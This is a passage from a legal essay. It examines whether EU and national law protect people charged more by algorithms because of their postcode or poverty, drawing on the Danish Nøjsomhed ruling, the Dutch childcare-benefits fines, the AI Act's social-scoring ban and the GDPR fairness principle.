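The first major test came on 23 November 2026, when the Danish Supreme Court ruled on a different estate, Nøjsomhed in Helsingør. The court had suspended its pending cases in December 2022 to wait for the EU judgment, according to the referral order of the Eastern High Court (2023). Nøjsomhed had been on the government's list of ghettos since 2018. To get it off the list, the housing association Boliggården adopted a redevelopment plan and in January 2020 told tenants in seven stairwells that they would have to move. *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, puts the number of terminated leases at 91, while Utrop's *Oppsigelser i «getto-område» var ikke diskriminering*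 (2026) gives 96 flats.

The tenants lost. The court's notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026), states that using the non-Western criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. Reuters reports that the court considered the criterion neutral and not a measure of ethnic origin. Even if Boliggården had aimed to reduce the non-Western share to 50% or less, that would not have been direct discrimination. According to the summary quoted in B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026), nothing in the case gave the court grounds to find indirect discrimination.

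As reported, this reasoning fits poorly with the EU judgment. The Court of Justice had distinguished the Danish criterion from country of birth alone and told national courts to consider why the legislature adopted it. Eddie Khawaja, the tenants' lawyer, complained to Jyllands-Posten that the judges had read the law without listening to his arguments about the reality (*Højesteret*, 2026). But the Court of Justice had left the final assessment to national courts, and Frederik Waage, a Danish law professor, told Reuters that the Danish courts were taking full advantage of this leeway.

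The finding on indirect discrimination matters most for rules like the electricity company's, and it is close to the difficulty that de Vries and Ganty had predicted. If "non-Western" does not measure ethnic origin, then showing that most evicted tenants were non-Western does not show that any ethnic group was worse off. Danish official statistics record where people and their parents come from, not their ethnicity. If Alice lived in Denmark, she might prove that the deposit affects 60% of the company's non-Western customers and 4.4% of the others, and still lose because she had not counted customers by ethnic group.

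## Poverty and place of residence as protected grounds

In the second version of Alice's story, her postcode stands out only for being poor, so counting customers would not help her in any country. She would need another ground to claim that the higher deposit is discriminatory.

A woman who has to deposit 1,000 euros because of her postcode could try to claim discrimination based on low income, social origin or place of residence. Low income refers to the money she has now, social origin to the family and class she comes from, and place of residence to her address. The three often coincide in a poor area, but not always. A well-paid engineer from a wealthy family who moves into the same postcode also has to deposit 1,000 euros, while a cleaner on the minimum wage in the next postcode deposits 100. The engineer could complain only about residence.

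The company's software reads only the address, so the company differentiates directly by residence and at most indirectly by income or origin. To rely on low income, Alice would need the same kind of figures as for ethnic origin. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 10,000 customers are poor and 700 of them live in the postcode. The rule then affects 35% of poor customers and 3.75% of the others. Many countries publish income figures for small areas, so a disadvantage to poor customers may be easier to prove than one to an ethnic group. A disadvantage based on social origin would be much harder to prove, because hardly any statistics exist on the occupations of electricity customers' parents.

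### The directives and the Charter

None of the four EU directives names low income, social origin or residence, and the Court of Justice does not add grounds to them. In *Kaltoft* (C-354/13, 2014), a Danish childminder claimed that his municipality had dismissed him because of his obesity. The Court held that EU law does not prohibit discrimination because of obesity as such, although obesity can count as a disability if it causes a long-term limitation at work. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, concludes from this and similar judgments that the Court is unlikely to protect groups such as dog owners or video gamers. Poverty is harder to protect than obesity, because no ground in the directives could cover it without a link to ethnic origin.

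Article 21 of the Charter looks more promising, since it names both "social origin" and "property". The United Nations committee on economic and social rights interprets social origin as inherited social status, which would not cover someone from a comfortable family who lost her job last year. But Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a handbook by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the Strasbourg court in which the term has a wider meaning that includes "poverty and homelessness". The ground of property can protect people who own little. The Convention also names this ground, and in *Chassagnou* (1999) the Strasbourg court found that a French law discriminated on it by letting large landowners, but not small ones, keep their land out of a communal hunting scheme.

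Alice would still have to use the Charter against a private company. Custers thinks it likely that people can invoke Article 21 against companies, even though Article 51 does not mention them. In *Egenberger* (C-414/16, 2018), the Court of Justice allowed a job applicant to rely on Article 21 against a church organisation that wanted a Protestant employee. But the Employment Equality Directive already governed that dispute, and Alice would need EU legislation that governs hers. The best candidate is probably the Electricity Directive of 2019, which entitles households to electricity at "non-discriminatory prices" and lists no protected grounds. It is uncertain whether a deposit counts as part of the price, and whether a court would then interpret "property" in Article 21 to include poverty.

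### *Carson* and *Garib*

The European Convention on Human Rights also prohibits discrimination on grounds of "other status". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the Strasbourg court reads this phrase in line with the grounds that Article 14 names, so it does not cover every difference between people. It does cover residence. *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010) concerned thirteen pensioners who had worked most of their lives in Britain before emigrating to South Africa, Australia or Canada. Britain raised pensions in line with prices for people at home and in some other countries, but not in these three. Annette Carson's basic pension had stayed at £67.50 a week since 2000.

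The Court accepted that place of residence is an aspect of personal status, but the pensioners lost by eleven votes to six. The majority did not consider them comparable to pensioners in Britain, where the cost of living and the taxes that fund pensions are different, or to those in countries that had agreed with Britain to increase pensions. Alice's comparison is much simpler, since her neighbour buys the same electricity from the same company. But she would still have to show that her complaint falls within the scope of another Convention right, and a court would probably not examine the difference in treatment very strictly. According to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the Strasbourg court requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently because of ethnic origin, sex or sexual orientation, but is more lenient about characteristics that people can choose. It took the more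 lenient approach to immigration status in *Bah v United Kingdom* (2011), and could easily do the same for an address.

Poverty came before the Court in *Garib v Netherlands* (2017). Rohiniedevie Garib, a single mother of two who lived on benefits, rented a home in Tarwewijk, a deprived part of Rotterdam. Her landlord wanted to renovate the home and offered her a larger one in the same district. Under a Dutch law for struggling districts, she needed a permit to move there. The city refused it in 2007 because she had lived in the region for less than six years and had no income from work. A newcomer with a low-paid job could have qualified. Like the Danish housing law, the Dutch law was meant to change who lived in an area, but it used the source of residents' income rather than their background.

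Garib lost by twelve votes to five. The majority examined her freedom to choose where to live and accepted that the Netherlands could use such a rule to stop these districts from declining. It did not consider discrimination because she had not raised Article 14 in time. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, joined by Judge Vehabović, dissented. He thought that Article 14 prohibits discrimination against the poor and that the Court should have treated the case on that basis.

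The Court avoided the question again in *Lăcătuş v Switzerland* (2021). Geneva had fined a destitute Roma woman for begging and jailed her for five days when she did not pay. The Court found a violation of her right to private life and saw no need to examine discrimination separately. It has accepted residence as a protected status but given it little weight, and it has not settled whether poverty is one.

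### National law

According to the table of national legislation in Chopin and Germaine, twelve of the 27 member states name some form of wealth, social status or social origin in their general equality legislation. Ireland has a narrower ground, housing assistance, which protects tenants whom landlords reject for receiving rent support. Only France names place of residence.

The French parliament made place of residence a protected ground in 2014, five years after the mayor of La Courneuve, a poor suburb of Paris, began a campaign for it. Many residents there believed that employers discarded their applications because of their address. Since 2016, French law has also protected people who are particularly vulnerable because of their economic situation, if their vulnerability is apparent or the discriminator knows about it.

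In France, Alice would therefore not need any statistics. The company charges her more because of where she lives, and it would have to justify the deposit. Alice and the engineer could both make all the arguments about smaller deposits and clean payment records without anyone asking about her neighbours' ethnic origin. The ground of economic vulnerability would help them less, since the software has no data on income. French law also allows measures that favour residents of certain areas to promote equal treatment, so a residence ground need not rule out free debt advice for the same postcode.

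Belgian law lists property and, since a 2023 amendment, "social origin or condition", but not residence, so Alice would have to show that the rule affects poor customers more than others, as in the example where it affects 35% of them. Finnish law lists specific characteristics and also covers "other personal characteristics". Chopin and Germaine add that "origin" in the Finnish act includes societal origin. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal prohibited a credit score that used place of residence among other characteristics.

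Outside Europe, the Canadian province of Quebec has prohibited discrimination because of "social condition" since the 1970s, including by private businesses. Its courts interpret the term as a person's standing in society, based on factors such as income, occupation and education, together with the prejudices other people attach to that standing. People on welfare have successfully used the prohibition against landlords who refused to rent to them.

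| Law | Low income | Social origin | Place of residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directives | No | No | No |
| Article 21 Charter | Possibly, as property or social origin | Yes | Not named |
| Article 14 Convention | Possibly, as property or other status | Yes | Accepted in *Carson* |
| France | Yes, as economic vulnerability | Possibly, as "origin" | Yes |
| Belgium | Yes, as property or social condition | Yes | No |
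| Finland | Possibly, as a personal characteristic | Yes, as part of "origin" | Possibly, as a personal characteristic |
| Germany | No | No | No |
| Quebec | Yes, as social condition | Partly, as social condition | No |

### What the constitutions list

Custers compared the equality provisions in the constitutions of all 27 EU member states and found that about half prohibit discrimination based on wealth and social status. Thirteen constitutions have an exhaustive list of grounds and fourteen do not, including those of Ireland, Latvia and Luxembourg, which name no grounds. The lists range from two grounds in Belgium and Denmark to twelve in Bulgaria and Slovakia, with an average of seven.

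The comparison has limits, most of which Custers acknowledges. It relies on English translations, some of which may be out of date, and does not cover pending reforms. It also combines related terms into fifteen categories, so social origin, ancestry and birth count as one. Most importantly, it leaves out ordinary legislation and case law, so the figure of about half is a poor guide to where Alice would win. The Belgian constitution has one of the shortest lists in the Union, but Belgian legislation protects her against discrimination based on property. Italy's constitution, by contrast, mentions "personal and social conditions", but the decrees that implement the EU directives name neither.

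It also matters whether people can invoke the constitution against a company. Chopin and Germaine report that constitutional equality provisions generally bind only the state or do not apply directly, but can apply between private parties in ten member states, including Portugal and Spain. The Portuguese constitution lists "economic situation" as a protected ground, so Alice might have a case in Portugal even though the country's general anti-discrimination act covers only ethnic origin and related grounds.

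### Whether poor areas need protection

The argument for a new protected ground has three premises: charging people more because their area is poor deepens inequality, the people affected cannot easily avoid it, and the existing grounds do not cover it. Opponents can dispute each premise.

Prices based on location can make poor people poorer. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an American online shop that charged more in rural areas, where the nearest competitor could be hours away, than in large cities. People in large cities were richer on average, so richer customers tended to pay less. Even a refundable deposit can cost poor people more. If Alice has to borrow the extra 900 euros at 12% interest, it costs her 108 euros a year. The engineer, who takes the 900 euros out of a savings account that pays 2%, loses 18 euros a year.

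Decisions based on location can also disadvantage wealthy people. Custers mentions food deliveries that cost up to 50% more in wealthy neighbourhoods. Those customers could also complain if place of residence were a protected ground, but not if the ground were economic vulnerability.

The more serious objection is that higher prices can reflect higher costs. Suppose burglars break into 4% of homes a year in a poor area and 1% in a quiet one, and take goods worth 3,000 euros on average. The insurer's expected cost is 120 euros for a home in the poor area and 30 for one in the quiet area. If it charged everyone 75 euros, a competitor could win over its customers in the quiet area by charging them 40. Zuiderveen Borgesius accepts that insurance needs some differentiation of this kind and that it can be fair for high-risk customers to pay more. But he warns that too much differentiation could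 make insurance unaffordable for some people and undermine the sharing of risk.

The competitor's offer is a problem for one insurer acting alone, but less of a problem under a legal ban, because the ban would bind all insurers. Insurers still sell car insurance even though they may no longer charge men and women different premiums. But a ban would make households in the quiet area pay 45 euros more than their homes cost to insure, and some of those households are poor too.

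This objection does not justify every price that a company links to risk. In Alice's postcode, unpaid debts came to 50 euros per customer over the five years that the software examined. If the company keeps her deposit for five years and she pays interest throughout, the extra 900 euros costs her 540 euros in interest, more than ten times the company's expected loss on an average customer there. A rule requiring companies to justify such differences would have little effect on the burglary premium but would restrict the deposit.

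The second premise is that people cannot easily escape poverty or a poor area. Poverty can change, unlike ethnic origin, and people can move house. But Garib could not even move within her own district, and many people can only afford the rent in a poor area. It is also doubtful that protection should depend on whether a characteristic can change. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the law protects religion, which people can change, but lets universities and music schools consider intelligence or talent, which people cannot choose. They prefer to ask whether prejudice or stereotypes lie behind a decision and whether the group is vulnerable. Scholars still debate whether low-income groups meet this test, as they acknowledge.

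Poverty is also hard to define. The EU's statistical office counts people as at risk of poverty if their household's disposable income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. A law using this threshold would protect someone at 59% but not someone at 61%, even if their circumstances were otherwise the same. A ground of "financial status" avoids the threshold by covering everybody, as age does. But then a bank that checks a loan applicant's salary would be differentiating on a protected ground, as would a museum that offers cheaper tickets to unemployed people. The law would need many exceptions, or would have to let those who differentiate justify it case by case.

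The third premise, that existing grounds miss the problem, is true of the example but less so of most real cities. Wachter thinks people can rarely link a group created by an algorithm to a protected one in practice. That is plausible for users of a certain web browser but less so for residents of poor neighbourhoods, since poverty and an immigrant background often go together. A new ground would probably matter most to people who suspect ethnic discrimination but cannot get the figures to prove it, and to people in poor areas where almost everyone belongs to the ethnic majority.

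Custers raises a different worry, that an "ever-expanding list" of grounds may weaken the protection of each. This could happen if equality bodies had to divide the same budget among more complaints, or if courts became used to accepting weak justifications. But Custers offers no evidence that it has happened, and the Strasbourg court has protected place of residence for years without relaxing its standard for ethnic origin.

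### Closed, open and hybrid lists

A legislator who wants to help Alice could leave the list of protected grounds open instead of adding a new one. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguish between which grounds the law covers and which justifications for unequal treatment it accepts. Either can be closed or open. For direct discrimination, most of the EU directives have a closed list of grounds and a closed list of exceptions. For indirect discrimination, they combine a closed list of grounds with an open justification. Article 20 of the Charter, under which everyone is "equal before the law", leaves both open.

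With a closed list, companies know in advance what they may not do, and elected legislators decide which grounds are protected. But companies can easily get around such a list, even by accident. Some Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their house number included a letter, such as 4A. No closed list covers house numbers, and a legislature that added them would have to amend the list again when the insurers' software found another pattern. With a fully open list, a customer could challenge the use of house numbers directly. But a car owner could also challenge a tax that is slightly higher than the tax on another type of car, and courts would have to hear both cases without guidance on which grounds are serious.

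Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius generally favour a hybrid in which both the grounds and the exceptions are "semi-closed", meaning that the law gives examples and lets courts add to them. For algorithms, they keep the semi-closed list of grounds but leave the possible justifications open, as Article 14 of the Convention and Article 21 of the Charter do. Software can differentiate in so many ways, from online prices to predictive policing, that no legislator could write a useful list of acceptable reasons.

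They give four reasons for the illustrative list of grounds. First, a court can compare a new ground with the named ones and ask whether it reflects similar prejudice. Second, claimants do not have to connect a postcode or a car brand to ethnic origin or sex before a court will hear them. Third, the list leaves room for people like Alice, who can argue that the company treats her like the 5% who do not pay, although she has no record of missed payments. Fourth, courts can gradually recognise low socio-economic status as a ground on which unequal treatment needs strong reasons.

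Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius would keep the existing rules for particular fields and add a general clause to national law as a safety net, which people could invoke against companies as well as public bodies. They do not want a special equality law for AI, or new grounds added one by one to closed lists. They admit that a general clause would give companies less certainty. That seems tolerable for the electricity company. It would need a good reason for charging some customers ten times as much as others, which it ought to have anyway, but it would not have to guess which of its criteria a court might one day call a protected ground.

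In his 2020 article, Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that any additional rules should be sector-specific, because a wrong prediction is far worse in a criminal case than in advertising. The two proposals fit together reasonably well. An energy regulator could cap deposits or require suppliers to accept proof of past payments, which would help Alice more quickly than a lawsuit. The general clause would cover sectors that no regulator has thought about.

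### Groups without a name

A general clause still depends on the claimant being able to say how the company classified her. Wachter discusses groups whose members may be unable to do this. Some of the groups that algorithms use are easy to understand but unprotected, such as gamblers, single parents and poor people. Others are based on data that people cannot interpret, such as mouse movements or the pixels of a photograph, or on distinctions that only the software makes.

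Wachter first tests algorithmic groups against the usual reasons for protecting a characteristic: that people cannot change it or should not have to, that it is irrelevant to the decision, that the group has a history of being oppressed, or that it matters socially. Most algorithmic groups do not meet these criteria. People who move a mouse slowly, for example, have no history of being oppressed for it. Nor is it easy to argue that such characteristics are irrelevant, because the technology is meant to find connections where people see none. If people who like the colour green repay their loans more often, that preference becomes relevant to the lender.

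Wachter therefore proposes a theory of "artificial immutability". A person may be able to change how she moves her mouse, but if she cannot know that this affects a decision, or how, her group is in practice as fixed as a characteristic she was born with. Wachter traces this to five features of algorithmic groups: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack of a social concept. Suppose the electricity company replaced its postcode rule with a model that uses 400 characteristics and is retrained every month. Alice might have to pay the high deposit in March but not in April, and nobody could tell her what had changed. She could not plan around such a rule, and Wachter argues that the law should protect people's ability to plan their lives and pursue their goals.

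The theory fits this model much better than it fits the original postcode rule. A postcode is stable, everyone knows what it is, and the company could explain its rule in one sentence. Poverty limits people's choices, but software did not cause that. But one part of the theory does apply to Alice. Wachter thinks that transparency is not enough if people have no control over the criterion, and a letter explaining the postcode rule would not change Alice's deposit.

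The limits of a right to control the criteria are harder to define. Employers and universities reward mathematical ability, which people control only in part. Wachter cites the scholar Patrick Shin's view that selecting for it is not discrimination in the legal sense. Wachter would also require criteria to be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable, which would exclude mouse movements more clearly than mathematical ability. Courts would have to develop these standards almost from nothing, or legislators would have to write them into law.

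### The ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act already protects people against some unfavourable treatment without requiring a protected ground. Since February 2025, it has banned certain uses of AI to evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. It binds private companies as well as public authorities, and protects groups as well as individuals. It could therefore protect the residents of a poor neighbourhood whatever their ethnic origin.

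Alice's deposit shows how narrow the ban may be. The company used electricity customers' payment records to set deposits for electricity customers, so the context is the same. She could argue that 1,000 euros is disproportionate to her behaviour, since she has always paid her bills. But the company looked at her address once, when she applied, and did not evaluate her over a period of time. A single postcode rule also may not be AI under the Act. Under Recital 31, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and the company would say that predicting unpaid bills is such an evaluation.

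The position would be different if the company bought two years of Alice's supermarket purchase data and used a machine learning model to turn it into a reliability score. The data would cover a long period and have no obvious connection with her electricity contract. If the score then raised her deposit, she would have a good argument that the company had broken the ban, even if she were rich and lived in a wealthy neighbourhood.

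## Whether the fairness principle in data protection law fills the gap

The ban on social scoring probably does not cover Alice's original deposit, but the electricity company must also comply with Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires controllers to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The fairness requirement covers every use of personal data, including a postcode, and applies whether or not an employee makes the final decision. If an unjustified disadvantage is enough to make processing unfair, Alice could complain about her deposit without naming a protected ground.

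The GDPR does not define fairness. PANELFIT's *The GDPR Main Principles* (2022), guidance from an EU-funded research project, contrasts it with lawfulness, which a controller achieves by having one of the six legal bases. Fairness has its ordinary meaning, which PANELFIT takes to exclude, for example, manipulating people. PANELFIT suggests that the regulation may include the principle as a fallback for cases its detailed articles do not explicitly cover. A high deposit in a poor postcode with a mixed population looks like such a case.

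### How fairness came to include discrimination

Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, links fairness to discrimination. To ensure "fair and transparent processing", a controller that profiles people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies and prevent "discriminatory effects" based on listed characteristics, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The list closely follows the special categories of data, so it leaves out sex and age. Read literally, it would not cover hiring software that disadvantages women, which is very unlikely to be the intention. PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions* connects the recital to Article 21 of the Charter, which has a longer and open list, and calls discrimination "a dramatic violation of the fairness principle".

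A recital is not binding by itself. Grasso explains in the 2023 book *GDPR Feasibility and Algorithmic Non-Statutory Discrimination* that the Court of Justice does not let a recital contradict the wording of an article but often uses recitals to resolve ambiguities. The word "fairly" is ambiguous enough for Recital 71 to help interpret it.

The European Data Protection Board went further in its guidelines on data protection by design, the duty to build data protection into a system from the start. Under the 2019 draft, fairness meant that processing must not be "detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the person concerned. The final 2020 version changed this to "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading". The two added adverbs affect how far Alice can rely on the principle.

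### Two readings of "discriminatory"

On a narrow reading, "discriminatory" refers only to unequal treatment on protected grounds, so the fairness principle gives victims of discrimination a second set of remedies but protects no one else. On a wide reading, the word covers any disadvantage that the controller cannot justify. The Board's final wording favours the narrow reading, since processing can be "unlawfully discriminatory" only if some law forbids the discrimination. But the same sentence also rules out "unjustifiably detrimental" processing, which need not involve a protected ground. That phrase could therefore achieve much of what the wide reading would.

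If 600 of the 1,000 customers in Alice's postcode belong to an ethnic minority, the deposit is probably indirect discrimination, and it is unfair on both readings. If only 100 do, the narrow reading does not protect her. On the wide reading, an authority would compare Alice with her neighbour in the next postcode, note the 900 euro difference and ask the company to justify it. The company would give the same reasons as in a discrimination case and would probably fail in the same way. Nobody would have to count ethnic groups or decide who is poor, and the well-paid engineer could make the same complaint.

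The Board's guidelines also state that controllers should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to the people whose data they process. Unpaid bills are an ordinary risk of selling electricity on credit, and the deposit moves that risk to the customers. Taken literally, the statement would rule out the neighbour's 100 euro deposit too, so it probably covers only disproportionate transfers of risk. The guidelines also do not bind courts.

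The two readings would also lead to different results in hiring. Grasso describes a company that found that commuting distance predicted how long employees would stay, but left it out of its hiring algorithm because housing patterns correlate with race. On the narrow reading, that correlation is the only reason to hesitate to use distance. On the wide reading, an applicant from a distant suburb could object even in a city without such a correlation, and the employer would have to explain why the commute should count against someone who is willing to make it.

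### Hacker and Grasso

Philipp Hacker's *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is an influential argument for combining the two laws. Hacker thinks the categories of EU non-discrimination law do not easily fit algorithmic decisions, and victims can hardly prove their case without access to the data and the model. Hacker would use the tools of data protection law, including impact assessments and audits, to enforce the concepts of non-discrimination law.

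This would help people whom non-discrimination law already covers. An audit could reveal that the high deposit falls disproportionately on the electricity company's minority customers. If the deposit affected minority and other customers equally, the audit would reveal no discrimination to enforce the law against, and Alice would be no better off.

Grasso wants to help people in her position too. His main example is dog owners, whom an algorithm might treat as bad credit risks. No directive protects them, and they are spread so evenly across society that a claim of indirect discrimination would probably fail. Grasso argues that Article 22 of the GDPR nevertheless prohibits automated decisions that penalise a person for something with no reasonable connection to what she is asking for. He relies on the words "inter alia" in Recital 71 and on Article 22's reference to "legitimate interests",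 which is broader than "rights".

Grasso argues that relevance must depend on human rationality, even if the company answers that its algorithm has found more late payment among dog owners. This avoids the difficulty Wachter saw in calling any characteristic irrelevant once software has found a correlation. But someone still has to decide which correlations make sense to a human being. A postcode has a more obvious connection to an electricity contract than a dog has to a loan, although where Alice lives still reveals little about whether she pays.

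Grasso's textual arguments are weaker than his example. In Recital 71, "inter alia" comes before "discriminatory effects", which suggests that controllers must prevent other bad effects, not that the list of grounds is open. Article 22 mentions "legitimate interests" in its provisions on safeguards for permitted decisions, not in the prohibition. Grasso also accepts that rules against discrimination restrict freedom of contract and therefore need an explicit legal basis. He makes this point to oppose stretching the lists of protected grounds, but a company could use it against his reading of Article 22.

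The GDPR's drafting history is also a problem for Grasso's argument. The European Parliament had proposed an explicit ban on profiling that has the effect of discriminating on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggested something similar in 2015. The final text followed the Council's version, which had no such ban. Grasso reports that Pehrsson, among others, concluded that Article 22 has relatively little to do with discrimination. Grasso considers the omission far-sighted because it avoided tying the article to old categories.

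The deletion of a narrow ban is weak evidence that the legislators wanted a wider one. On the same day, they adopted the data protection directive for the police, which bans discriminatory profiling, so they evidently knew how to write such a rule.

Article 5(1)(a) is a better basis for the wide reading than Article 22. It contains no list of grounds, and a company cannot escape it by having an employee approve the computer's result.

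### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch data protection authority has used fairness in this way, though for a familiar ground of discrimination. The benefits office of the Dutch tax administration had wrongly treated parents as fraudsters, and some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros. According to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), the government resigned over the scandal in early 2021. In November 2021, the authority fined the finance minister, as controller, 2.75 million euros.

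The decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), covers three uses of nationality. The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need because Dutch nationality was enough for the benefit. It had also used nationality in a risk model and in fraud investigations.

The risk model was a self-learning algorithm that scored all applications every month on dozens of indicators. Employees then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score in combination with other indicators.

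In its fraud investigations, the office regularly counted applications by nationality without any specific suspicion. It ran 213 database searches between May 2018 and February 2019 and requested people's nationality in every one. In 2014, after signs of fraud, it had asked for extra information on all Ghanaian applicants (6,074 people) and all Bulgarian applicants in a certain period (363 people).

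The authority first examined whether these uses were lawful. The office needed some information on nationality, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands legally. But the risk model could have used an indicator that treated Dutch citizens, registered EU citizens and other foreigners with a valid residence permit alike. A German parent entitled to the benefit would then have had the same score as a Dutch one, other things being equal. Because this less intrusive option existed, using Dutch nationality alone was unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

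The authority then considered fairness separately. It held that processing is unfair if it conflicts with fundamental rights, including the prohibition of discrimination in Article 21 of the Charter. It tested whether the controller distinguished between sufficiently comparable cases, whether this led to a disadvantage, and whether there was no reasonable and objective justification. The risk model and the fraud investigations both failed this test. A higher chance of an extra check counted as a disadvantage, even if the parent kept the benefit. For the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches, the authority required very weighty reasons, as the Strasbourg court does for suspect grounds, and found none.

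The fairness principle was useful here because more specific rules did not fit. Nationality is not a special category of data, and the Racial Equality Directive excludes it. Article 22 would have been a poor basis for challenging the risk model, because employees assessed the applications it selected. The four-part test also contains no list of grounds, so it would work unchanged for a postcode.

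But nationality is already a recognised ground of discrimination. The Charter restricts discrimination based on it, and the European Court of Human Rights has long treated it as suspect. So the authority did not have to decide whether an unjustified disadvantage would be unfair whatever the ground.

The fines also depended less on fairness than the findings did. The authority imposed 750,000 euros for keeping the second nationalities and a million each for the risk model and the fraud investigations. It imposed all three because the office had no legal basis, and it considered the unfairness only in setting the amounts. The usual maximum for each was 750,000 euros, so the discrimination added at most 500,000 euros to the total. The minister accepted the findings, so no court examined the reasoning. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, nevertheless presented the case as one about equality.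 IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes him as saying that "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had breached people's right to equal treatment.

In 2022 the authority fined the tax administration another 3.7 million euros over a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom it linked to possible fraud. WTOP reports that an internal investigation found that staff had been instructed to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, describes violations that include the missing legal basis, incorrect data, poor security and the late involvement of the internal privacy supervisor. It does not mention unfairness, although discrimination based on appearance would have been an obvious case of it. An authority has little need to rely on the vague fairness principle when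 it can prove a breach of a more precise rule.

### A passenger's title

The *Mousse* case about train tickets shows how far a more precise rule than fairness can go. After the CNIL rejected the association's complaint in 2021, the Court of Justice (CJEU) resolved the dispute mainly through data minimisation. According to the CJEU's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), SNCF Connect could address customers in generic, inclusive terms unrelated to gender. The Court considered this workable and less intrusive than asking for their titles.

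France's highest administrative court ruled on 31 July 2025 that the railway could no longer require passengers to give a gender title, according to ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets*. The Conseil d'État's *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory* adds that offering some services based on gender does not justify asking every passenger for one.

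Neither the EU equality directives nor Article 21 of the Charter explicitly lists gender identity. A discrimination claim by a passenger who is neither a "Monsieur" nor a "Madame" would therefore have been difficult. It would first have raised the question of whether choosing the wrong title is a disadvantage at all, which the data minimisation principle made unnecessary to answer.

Alice cannot use this argument directly, because the electricity company needs her address to supply her. But the company must still show that using the address to set her deposit is necessary. The judgment, excerpted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, requires a court to ask whether the controller could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less restrictive means.

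Suppose the company exempted anyone with proof of a clean payment record from the higher deposit. Of the 1,000 customers in the postcode, 950 will pay their bills and 50 will not. If 800 of the reliable customers and 5 of the others can provide the proof, the company asks 195 customers for the 1,000-euro deposit instead of the whole postcode. It still holds the full deposit from 45 of the 50 who will not pay. The company could object that the exemption is not "just as effective" because it holds only 100 euros from each of the other five, which costs it 4,500 euros. A court that gave weight to the word "reasonably" would probably not accept this objection, because the loss is so small.

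The Court also held that a possible right to object does not count in assessing necessity. The electricity company therefore could not defend an unnecessary use of Alice's postcode by pointing out that she could object to it.

### What stands in the way

A company that wants to comply with the fairness principle cannot look up what the principle forbids. This matters more if a breach can lead to a fine of millions. Non-discrimination law also uses open terms, such as "appropriate" and "necessary", but courts have clarified them over decades. The Dutch authority's four-part test would give companies similar guidance. However, companies know from the protected grounds when they have to think about justification, and the wide reading removes that signal. The electricity company would have to be ready to justify every price difference based on personal data.

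The vagueness also matters for fines. Under the fining policy that the Dutch authority applied in the benefits case, the fine for breaching Article 5(1)(a) depends on which underlying provision the controller breached. In that case, it was Article 6, on legal bases. It is not obvious which fine would apply to a controller whose only fault was unfairness.

But authorities can find unfairness without such support. In 2023 the Irish authority fined TikTok 345 million euros over its handling of children's data, and one of the breaches was an unfair design that nudged children towards public settings. That case concerned manipulation, which is close to the ordinary meaning of unfairness. Authorities have used the principle far less often against unequal treatment on unlisted grounds. The Dutch benefits case involved nationality, and *Mousse* was decided on necessity. A Dutch case about student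 grants, covered in the next section, is closer to Alice's situation. With so few cases, it would be risky for Alice to rely on the wide reading alone, though that reading may still be right.

Article 5 requires data to be processed lawfully and fairly, and the Dutch authority treated these as separate requirements. A company would therefore also have difficulty arguing that a valid legal basis makes processing lawful even if the outcome is unfair. The separate fairness requirement matters least if the company relies on a legitimate interest, because an unfair disadvantage already counts against the company in the balancing test. It matters most if the company relies on consent, which, if valid, provides a legal basis without any weighing of interests. Alice might consent to an address check because she needs electricity, and fairness would then be the main limit on what the company could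 do with the result.

Even on the wide reading, the principle governs only the processing of personal data. If the company charged every customer in the country a deposit of 1,000 euros, the deposit would be just as hard on poor households, but it would not depend on what the company knew about any customer. Consumer law or energy regulation would be a better basis for challenging it.

The remaining difficulty, which Mann and Matzner stress, is that data protection rights belong to individuals, while a postcode rule harms a group. For example, the right to correct inaccurate data does not cover the rule itself. Von Ungern-Sternberg explains in *Discriminatory AI and the Law* that this right covers verifiable errors but generally not how a company draws inferences, which is why some scholars want a right to reasonable inferences. Grasso adds that people often do not know they belong to a group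 created by an algorithm, so they can hardly organise.

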